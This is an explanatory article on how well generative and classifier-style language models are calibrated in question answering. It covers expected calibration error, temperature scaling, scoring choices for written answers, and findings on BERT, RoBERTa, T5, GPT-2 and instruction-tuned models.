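# Calibration of generative and classifier-style language models on question answering

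## What it means for a question-answering model to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If a calibrated model gives 200 answers a confidence of 70% each, about 140 of them are correct. Users can then rely on the confidence to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or discard it.

Around 2020, three reports seemed to disagree about whether language models are calibrated. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the text generator GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its own answers well calibrated. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa to choose among fixed options and found that both were calibrated on test data from the same source as the training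 data. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the text generators T5, BART and GPT-2 are well calibrated on question answering and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Whether the reports really conflict depends on what each group counted as an answer and which number they used as the confidence in it.

### What a language model outputs

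A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each step yields 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. After the words "The capital of France is", most of the probability might fall on "Paris", a little on "a" or "the", and tiny amounts on thousands of other tokens. To write an answer, the software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

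When the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that token can serve directly as the confidence. Longer answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and that it is not obvious how to turn the token probabilities of these wordings into one confidence. Besides token probabilities, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists confidence that a model states in words ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One model can be well calibrated on its token probabilities and badly calibrated on its stated confidence, or the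 reverse, so a claim of calibration means little unless the researchers say which signal they measured.

Developers train current models in two stages, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. The result is a base model, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Post-training then refines the base model, often so that it follows instructions or earns a higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how a text continues, but a post-trained model's probabilities also reflect whatever the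 later training favoured and need not be estimates of anything.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. They found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so outsiders have little evidence for checking whether this holds in the newest models.

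Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token (about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, about 4.6 for 1%), and training adjusts the model to lower the total. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. One might therefore hope that a model would be calibrated even if nobody trained it to be.

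A model trained on limited data can be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues studied mostly image classifiers and found that large modern ones were overconfident, unlike a small network of an older design. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in those examples, and this inflated confidence carries over to new ones.

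### The definition, and what it leaves out

In the form that Guo and colleagues gave it, perfect calibration means

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". A model is calibrated if, for every value of p, the share of correct answers among those with confidence p equals p. Calibration describes a model's performance on a set of questions and cannot apply to a single answer, which is either right or wrong. The same model may be calibrated on film trivia and poorly calibrated on tax law, so researchers distinguish in-domain test questions, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-domain questions, which do not.

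Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 40% is perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time is far more accurate, but if it gives every answer a confidence of 100%, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

The 40% model also shows that calibration alone can be of little use, because its confidence doesn't indicate which four answers in ten are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration because a model whose confidence tracks correctness flags its own errors. Strictly, this also requires ranking ability, which means giving right answers higher confidences than wrong ones. The definition of calibration doesn't include ranking ability, and they themselves give an example much like the 40% model, with a constant confidence of 70%.

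### Measuring the gap

Nobody can check the definition exactly on a finite test. Confidence varies continuously, and hardly any two answers share the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare, within each group, the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

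ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here m indexes the groups, nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. The table shows the formula applied to twenty invented answers, with the confidence scale divided into three equal intervals.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
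| High | 10 | 90% | 7 | 70% | 20 | 10 |
| Middle | 5 | 60% | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 5 | 20% | 2 | 40% | 20 | 5 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 15 percentage points, which many papers would print as 0.15.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. In the example, the middle group is on the diagonal, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. The high group has 90% confidence but only 70% accuracy, which puts it 20 points below the diagonal. It is overconfident, because its answers are right less often than its confidence implies. The low group has 20% confidence and 40% accuracy, so it is above the diagonal and underconfident. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so the ECE cannot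 be computed from the diagram alone. The two 20-point gaps in the example look the same, although one covers twice as many answers as the other.

The ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, adds a signed measure, the average confidence minus the overall accuracy. For the twenty answers, the average confidence is 65% and the accuracy is 60%, so the signed gap is +5 percentage points. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model slightly overconfident and miss the underconfidence in its low-confidence answers.

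### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce after training with temperature scaling. A model computes its probabilities by raising e to the power of each raw score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before this computation.

If a question has three options with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 2 the scores are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model still gives the same answer, so its accuracy does not change, but its confidence drops by about 20 percentage points. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which approach equal shares when T is very high. Temperatures below 1 sharpen them, and the top option's probability approaches 100% as T nears zero.

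Researchers choose T by finding the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out questions with known answers. By fitting this one number, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 points. They assumed, however, that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution, and a temperature fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. Nor would any single value of T correct both groups in the twenty invented answers. Raising the temperature lowers the confidence in every top option, which would narrow the gap in the overconfident high group but widen the gap in the underconfident low group.

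### How the grouping and the choice of answers change the error

If all twenty invented answers go into a single group, the average confidence is 65%, the accuracy is 60%, and the ECE falls from 15 points to 5. The ECE falls even though the model has not changed, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this defect and several others in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. When they compared recalibration methods on image datasets, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on which variant of the calibration error they used.

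Finer groups create a different problem, because the formula counts chance deviations in either direction as error, and small groups have large chance deviations. For example, five answers with a confidence of 50% cannot be exactly half right, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 10 points on them. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found this kind of bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models. A small ECE on a small test may therefore be entirely due to chance.

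The ECE is still sensitive to the number of groups in current models, particularly when they state their confidence as a number. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups. Most of the stated confidences were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a group's boundary moved many answers at once. There is no standard number of groups. Guo and colleagues used 15, and Desai and Durrett used 10.

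Which answers are counted matters at least as much. Counting only the ten most confident of the twenty invented answers gives an ECE of 20 points, and counting only the middle five gives zero. The ECE also usually uses only the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Nixon and colleagues object that this leaves the probabilities of the other options unchecked. Those probabilities matter when someone needs the second or third most likely answer, as a doctor weighing several diagnoses does.

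*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence that were available for different sets of answers. Stated confidence was available for 1,166 items and a signal called behavioral consensus for 2,451, so the like-for-like comparison was limited to the 842 questions that had all three. On those questions the models were right about 28% of the time. Stated confidence had a low ECE after recalibration because it stayed near that figure, and in nine of the ten experimental conditions it never rose above 50%. Behavioral consensus had a higher ECE, 7.0 points with 15 groups and 6.8 with 10, but it was a better guide to which answers were right because its resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between the groups, was about twice as high.

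## Using a language model as a classifier and as a generator

A language model can answer a question by dividing its probability among the answers on a list, or by writing its own answer one token at a time. Both methods give an answer a probability, but in the first it is the probability of choosing that answer from the list, and in the second it is the probability of writing that exact sequence of tokens.

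### Choosing from a fixed list

In SNLI, one of the tasks that Desai and Durrett used, each example is a pair of sentences, and the model classifies the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. BERT processes both sentences together and represents them as a vector (a long list of numbers). A small output layer, which researchers add for the task, converts the vector into three raw scores, one for each label. The softmax function, which temperature scaling modifies, then turns these scores into probabilities. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

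Researchers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on examples labelled by people. The loss is again the cross-entropy, now computed from the probability of the correct label, so training directly adjusts the number that researchers later read as the confidence. Suppose a task has two labels and the one the model favours is right 70% of the time. The average loss is 0.76 if the model gives that label a probability of 90%, but 0.61 if it gives it 70%. Training therefore pushes the confidence towards the accuracy, at least on the training examples.

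The list also defines which answers are possible. It contains the right label exactly once, and no two labels mean the same thing, so the model never splits the probability of one answer across different wordings.

### Writing an answer token by token

A generator writes its answer instead of choosing one from a list, and it continues until it produces a marker that ends the text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion different two-token answers, and there is no limit on an answer's length.

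A generator's cross-entropy loss is computed on individual tokens. It does not directly depend on whether the finished answer is true or on which other strings would have expressed the same answer. A researcher who wants a single confidence for the whole answer therefore has to choose how to compute it.

### Five scores for one answer

Write q for the question and a for an answer made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ. The **string probability** is the product of the token probabilities:

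P(a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The string probability of an answer is the probability that the model writes exactly that wording. Every extra token multiplies it by a number below one, so long answers score low even when each token is nearly certain. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give a string probability of about 35%.

The **length-normalised** form takes the nth root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

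S(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/n)

Researchers usually compute the logarithm of this score, which is the average log-probability per token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of models built by the AI company Anthropic, uses the average rather than the total because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, so a total would mix up length and difficulty. On trivia questions, right answers tended to have better averages than wrong ones, so the score is somewhat useful for ranking answers. But it isn't a probability, since its values over all possible strings don't add up to one, and there is no particular reason to expect an answer with a score of 0.7 to be right 70% of the time.

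The **candidate-normalised probability** compares the answer with a list C of candidates that somebody supplies:

P(a | q, C) = P(a | q) / Σ P(c | q), summed over every candidate c in C

For the **probability of an option letter**, the researcher prints the candidates in the prompt with a letter in front of each and reads the probability of the letter as the next token. It is common to divide by the total for all the letters:

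P(letter k) = P(k | q, options) / Σ P(j | q, options), summed over every letter j

**Sample agreement** uses no token probabilities at all. The researcher has the model answer the question N times, with the software picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counts the k samples that give the same answer:

A = k / N

These scores can be far apart. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. The model gives "George" a probability of 15% as the first token and "Eliot" a probability of 80% after "George", so the string probability of "George Eliot" is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The model may still favour Eliot over other authors, because most of the remaining 88% could be on other correct answers, such as "It was George Eliot", "The author is George Eliot" or "Mary Ann Evans", her real name. A researcher then supplies three wrong candidates, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens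 and Thomas Hardy, whose string probabilities are 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001.

| Score for "George Eliot" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.15 × 0.80 | 12% |
| Length-normalised form | √0.12 | 35% |
| Candidate-normalised probability | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001) | 92% |
| Probability of the option letter | 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01) | 94% |
| Sample agreement | 17 of 20 samples | 85% |

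If the model gets about 90% of such questions right, it looks severely underconfident when judged by its string probabilities and well calibrated when judged by its candidate-normalised probabilities, even though the model and the answer are the same in both cases.

Candidate normalisation makes a generator resemble a classifier, but the resulting confidence depends on which candidates the researcher lists. If the researcher adds "Mary Ann Evans" as a fifth candidate and the model gives that string a probability of 0.10, the confidence in "George Eliot" drops from 92% to 52%, although both names belong to the same person. If the researcher leaves Eliot off the list, the confidence in Jane Austen becomes 0.006 / 0.010, or 60%, because the division makes the probabilities add up to one even when every candidate is wrong.

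Sample agreement needs a rule for deciding which wordings count as the same answer. It is also misleading when a question has many good answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that the variety in a model's samples predicted success on programming problems less well as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. They measured accuracy on freely written answers, but to study calibration they used a list of options, averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and applied a softmax to the averages. For *Middlemarch*, this method would give George Eliot 68% rather than 92%, assuming that each name is two tokens long. When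 all the candidates have n tokens, averaging is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = n, so it flattens the confidences.

The ECE of the eleven models in this test ranged from 3.9 to 23.8 points. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option 95.7% of the time, but its average confidence was 12.3 points lower than its accuracy. The flattening may explain part of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same accuracy under the same scoring and was 3.8 points overconfident.

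### How well BERT and RoBERTa were calibrated

Desai and Durrett avoided the choice between scores because they used BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers throughout. They fine-tuned both models on three tasks and tested each model on data from the same source and from a different one:

- **Inference between sentences.** The models trained on SNLI. The out-of-domain test was MNLI, which has the same three labels but draws on several other kinds of text.
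- **Paraphrase detection.** The models trained on QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora that either do or do not mean the same thing. The out-of-domain test was TwitterPPDB, which consists of pairs of tweets.
- **Commonsense reasoning.** The models trained on SWAG, where they had to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The out-of-domain test was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit statistical biases in models of this kind.

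They sorted the answers into 10 groups by confidence and averaged the results over five fine-tuning runs. The table shows accuracy and ECE after ordinary training, and ECE after each of two attempts to reduce it.

| Test data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | BERT | 90.0% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
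| QQP (in-domain) | BERT | 90.3% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | BERT | 79.4% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | BERT | 73.5% | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 78.8% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | BERT | 87.6% | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 86.7% | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | BERT | 34.5% | 12.6 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
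| | RoBERTa | 41.7% | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

In-domain, the ECE was between 1.8 and 2.7 points. Out-of-domain, it was between 3.6 and 12.6 points, so the claim that these models are calibrated holds only for data like their training data. RoBERTa's confidence still fell on the harder data. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at least 81% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG. That is a drop of at least 27 points, compared with a 41-point drop in accuracy.

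Temperature scaling brought the in-domain ECE down to about 1 point but did little on HellaSWAG, because Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature on in-domain data. The SWAG temperatures were close to 1 (0.99 for BERT and 1.10 for RoBERTa), whereas HellaSWAG needed 3.61 and 2.77. A temperature of 0.99 changes almost nothing, so it is hard to see how it could have reduced BERT's ECE on SWAG from 2.5 points to 0.9. Perhaps the temperatures and the errors come from different runs.

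Label smoothing changes the target used in training. In ordinary training, the target is 100% on the correct label. With label smoothing, the target for a three-label example was 90% on the correct label and 5% on each of the others. This discourages extreme confidence everywhere. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 points to 2.1, but it raised ECE on all the in-domain tests, where ordinary training had already produced good probabilities. Someone choosing between the two methods would need to know in advance how much future questions will differ from the training data.

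In all of these tasks, the models chose from a list that included the right answer. The results therefore don't show how well BERT or any other model would be calibrated in open question answering, where it would have to produce the answer itself, such as a name, a date or an explanation.

### Classifiers that were overconfident

Using a network as a classifier does not guarantee good calibration. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied three years earlier also applied a softmax to a fixed list of labels and were trained with cross-entropy, yet most had an ECE of 4 to 10 points. The problem occurred with text as well as images. A network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics had an ECE of 8.0 points.

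Guo and colleagues' training curves show how this can happen. Late in training, a 110-layer image classifier's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the same images got worse. It was picking the right label more often but giving worse probabilities. The overconfident networks were large, but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that size was the cause.

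Desai and Durrett saw a mild version of this pattern in two small networks without BERT's pretraining. The one with 4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was more accurate in-domain than the one with 382,000, but had a higher ECE on all three tasks. But BERT and RoBERTa, which they list at 110 million parameters each, were more accurate and better calibrated than the small networks on QQP and SWAG.

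The obvious possible explanation for the difference is pretraining. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text and for longer, had a lower in-domain calibration error than BERT on every task. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but BERT's good calibration may be due as much to its pretraining as to its use as a classifier.

### Generators choosing among lettered options

Having a generator choose from a list helps separate the effect of how a model is used from the effect of the network itself. Kadavath and colleagues did this with four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. They gave each model a question, its options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:", then read the probability the model assigned to each letter.

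In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, LogiQA's logic questions and TruthfulQA's somewhat adversarial ones. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. The models had no added output layer or fine-tuning for these tests, so a network built to write text can give good probabilities for a list of options.

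In the same study, Kadavath and colleagues compared two prompt formats using the same network and questions. In the default format of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the model writes out its choice in full. Calibration was poorer in this format than when the options had letters and the model answered with a letter. Both prompts display the options, so the difference must come from what the model writes and how the researchers score it. The researchers had expected single-token answers to be easier to calibrate. They also thought it crucial for the model to see the options before choosing, since otherwise "Washington" would compete with "George Washington, the first US president".

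The models' success with lettered options depended on having concrete answers to compare. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. Their explanation is that ordinary multiple choice requires only relative weights. A model can give most of its probability to the best available option without a good estimate of whether that option is right, as with the 60% for Jane Austen. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge each of the other options separately and reject them all.

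Later models had the same difficulty. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that performance dropped by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, regardless of the model's size. The drop was 14.6% in mathematical reasoning and 48.1% in business ethics. It is plausibly smaller in mathematics because a model can work out the answer and see that it is missing from the options, which is harder to do with a question of judgement.

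Listing the answer options cannot fully offset the effect of later training, such as instruction tuning, on option-letter calibration. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) measured this calibration on MMLU for 15 models, using the probability of the chosen letter and dividing the answers into 10 groups. The test included four base models along with their instruction-tuned versions.

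| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 68.7% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 82.6% | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 60.1% | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 20.4 |

The base models are better calibrated here than BERT was on in-domain data. Each instruction-tuned model is worse calibrated than its base model, by about 3 to 19 points, even though both choose from the same answer letters.

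Small details of the prompt also affect measured calibration. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can treat the space before the letter as a separate token or as part of the letter's token. The figures in the table come from treating the letter and its space as one token. When the space is separate, the ECE of the base Gemma model rises from 1.7 points to 7.4. An evaluator could therefore mistake the effect of a formatting choice for a property of the model.

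Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether calibration worsens because of instruction tuning or because of the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. They compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions, with and without the template. Instruction tuning alone raised the ECE on MMLU by an average of 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7.

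This result agrees in direction with *Mind the Gap*, but the sizes are harder to interpret. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that counts the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. On that measure, a model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58% that gave every chosen answer a probability of 100% would score about 21 points, because the smaller errors on the rejected options lower the average. It would score about 42 if only the chosen answers counted. *Mind the Gap* reports 42.1, which suggests that the calculation may have differed from the description.

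Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback was badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

Reasoning before answering can also worsen a model's calibration. When *Mind the Gap* had the base Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning first, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 70.1%, but the ECE of the final letter also rose, from 0.5 points to 3.8. The letter may mostly repeat the conclusion of the reasoning, in which case its high probability is little evidence that the reasoning was sound. Saukkoriipi and colleagues excluded the DeepSeek R1 models from their calibration test because these models have to generate their reasoning before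 the answer.

### Turning a written answer into a true-or-false question

Most questions do not come with answer options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues proposed using the model first as a generator and then as a classifier. The model writes an answer, then receives a second prompt with the question, the proposed answer and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. The probability it assigns to the letter for "true" is called P(True). This confidence comes from a single token, however long the answer is, and is not reduced because the same answer could be worded in other ways.

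The researchers first tried the true-or-false format on ready-made answers from BIG-Bench, half of them right and half wrong. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but with 20 examples the calibration became reasonably good.

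Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs than for short ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general. This is evidence that the model can rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. The solved examples improved this ability less than they improved calibration.

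Kadavath and colleagues raised the possibility that a model may rate its own answers as too plausible simply because it produced them. They also noted that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. A chat template marks which text is the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each MMLU option in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked for P(True). P(True) for the same option averaged 15.8 points higher when it was in the assistant's message, and the ECE was 9.8 points higher.

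They call this an ownership bias, but they inserted all four options for every question, including the three the model would have rejected, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. The answer's position in the conversation raised the confidence. The practical remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking whether it is true. In GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model they tested, P(True) ECE was 7.7 points lower for answers in the user's message than for the same answers in the assistant's message.

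## The finding that T5, BART and GPT-2 are poorly calibrated

After Desai and Durrett reported good calibration results for BERT and RoBERTa, Jiang and colleagues asked whether models that generate text are also calibrated. They treated language models as "natural language generators that predict the next words" rather than as networks that output a label. They released the study in 2020 and published it in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2021.

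### Models and questions

Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a model trained to fill in missing pieces of web text. They repeated some of the tests on the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, and on two smaller generative models, BART (0.4 billion) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion).

Pretraining had not prepared these models for exam questions, so Jiang and colleagues also tested versions with further training. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) had already produced such a version of T5 in *UnifiedQA*, by fine-tuning it on eight question-answering datasets at once after converting every question and answer into plain text. In one example, the input is a question about what photosynthesis produces that helps plants grow, with the options (A) water, (B) oxygen, (C) protein and (D) sugar, and the model learns to write "sugar", not "D".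 Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BART and GPT-2 in the same way.

Their main multiple-choice result is an average over several datasets, including RACE (English exams from Chinese schools), MCTest (questions about simple stories) and SIQA (questions about social situations). The others appear to be two sets of school science questions, the harder half of ARC and the middle-school half of AI2's science questions. The researchers also used MMLU, which was much harder for the models of the time.

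### How the study scored answers

For a multiple-choice question, the prompt contained the question, the lettered options and sometimes a passage. The researchers measured the model's confidence in each option as the probability of its full text, normalised across the candidate options. They took the option with the highest confidence as the model's answer.

In an extractive question, the answer is a phrase, or span, from a passage. Scoring every possible span would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues drew up a short list for each question:

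1. They computed the probability of each possible first token and excluded tokens that do not occur in the passage.
2. They kept the ten most probable first tokens and located them in the passage.
3. They computed the string probability of every span starting at one of those places, up to a maximum length of, for example, 20 tokens.
4. They kept the five most probable spans and normalised over them.

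They considered adding datasets with free-form answers but left them out because they had no reliable way to recognise paraphrases of a correct answer, which are also correct.

The study therefore did not measure how well calibrated these models are when they generate answers. Khashabi and colleagues had let UnifiedQA generate an answer and then matched it to the option with the most similar wording, but Jiang and colleagues only computed the probability of each listed answer. Candidate normalisation is equivalent to applying a softmax to the logarithms of the string probabilities, so once the list is fixed, the calculation is the same as a classifier's. The only generative aspect left is that the raw scores come from a network trained to predict one token at a time.

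This way of scoring may have hurt calibration, since the models that Kadavath and colleagues later tested did better with letters than with written-out options. Jiang and colleagues did not test letters.

### Accuracy and calibration error

| Model | Accuracy, main tests | ECE, main tests | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | 31.3% | 23.1 | 26.8% | 24.8 |
| T5 11B | 35.9% | 20.6 | 27.4% | 23.5 |
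| BART | 29.5% | 22.5 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 large | 27.2% | 24.4 | not reported | not reported |
| UnifiedQA 3B | 76.9% | 9.5 | 43.7% | 22.2 |
| UnifiedQA 11B | 81.6% | 6.7 | 47.9% | 17.5 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 66.2% | 16.6 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 41.4% | 24.3 | not reported | not reported |

On the extractive questions, T5 3B had an accuracy of 19.1% and an ECE of 16.6 points, and UnifiedQA 3B had 40.1% and 11.4 points.

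In one especially bad case, the question asked which process produces oxygen and sugar. T5 gave "respiration" a confidence that rounds to 100% and "photosynthesis", the right answer, a confidence that rounds to 0%.

The 11-billion-parameter models were more accurate and better calibrated than the 3-billion ones. Jiang and colleagues note that Guo and colleagues had found larger image classifiers to be worse calibrated. Jiang's group suggests that language models differ because they train on so much text that the amount of data does not limit their performance. But size doesn't explain all the differences in the table. GPT-2 large has nearly twice as many parameters as BART, yet after the same fine-tuning it was 25 percentage points less accurate and its ECE was about 8 points higher.

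The results for the models without fine-tuning are weak evidence about generators in general, because these models could hardly do the task. Four of the five main datasets seem to have four options per question and SIQA has three, so random guessing would be right about 27% of the time, and GPT-2 large was right 27.2% of the time. On MMLU, T5 3B scored 26.8%, while guessing would score 25%.

A model with low accuracy can still be well calibrated, and Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks. The untuned models were poorly calibrated because they gave some options much higher probabilities than others, in a way that didn't reflect which options were right.

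The length of the options is one likely cause. If a model gives every token a probability of 20%, a two-token option has a string probability of 0.04 and a four-token option has 0.0016. Normalisation then gives the shorter option a confidence of 96%. Jiang and colleagues mention that generators trained in the usual way tend to prefer short outputs and common words. GPT-2's developers had reported good calibration a year earlier, but they measured it on answers that the model wrote itself.

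### Why the ECE figures are not comparable with BERT's

Desai and Durrett computed ECE using only the confidence of the label the model chose for each question. Jiang and colleagues sorted all the candidate answers into groups, including those the model did not choose. The instructions for their code, *lm calibration*, also describe computing the error from the probabilities of the candidate answers. Their histograms are further evidence of this, because many of the confidences are close to zero, while the chosen one of four options must have at least 25%.

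Counting rejected options makes the ECE smaller. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gives its chosen option 90% but is right only 70 times, so it is overconfident by 20 points, and the usual ECE is 20. The three rejected options share the remaining 10%, or 3.3% each. The right answer is among them 30 times, which means that 30 of the 300 rejected options, or 10%, are right. They are underconfident by 6.7 points. The average over all 400 candidates is

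(100 × 20 + 300 × 6.7) / 400 ≈ 10 points.

More generally, let K be the number of options and g the overconfidence gap on the chosen one. The confidences for a question add up to one, and exactly one option is right. Whatever the chosen option has in excess, the rejected ones must therefore lack, so each of them is underconfident by g/(K − 1) if they share the gap evenly. The chosen options are 1/K of all candidates, which gives

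pooled ECE = (1/K) × g + ((K − 1)/K) × g/(K − 1) = 2g/K.

The formula assumes that chosen and rejected options fall into different confidence groups. If some share a group, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, which lowers the pooled ECE. If all candidates were in one group, the pooled ECE would be zero for any model, because the average confidence and the average accuracy would both be 1/K.

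With four options, the gap is twice the pooled ECE, so UnifiedQA's 9.5 points would mean it was overconfident by about 19 points. This figure is only illustrative, because the number of options varied and Jiang and colleagues averaged the ECE over datasets. TensorFlow's *unified_qa* page describes the AI2 science questions as four-way multiple choice, and Khashabi and colleagues list three options for SIQA and four for the other datasets. With that mix, the estimate falls to about 18 points. On MMLU, where every question has four options, an ECE of 22.2 points would mean a gap of about 44 points.

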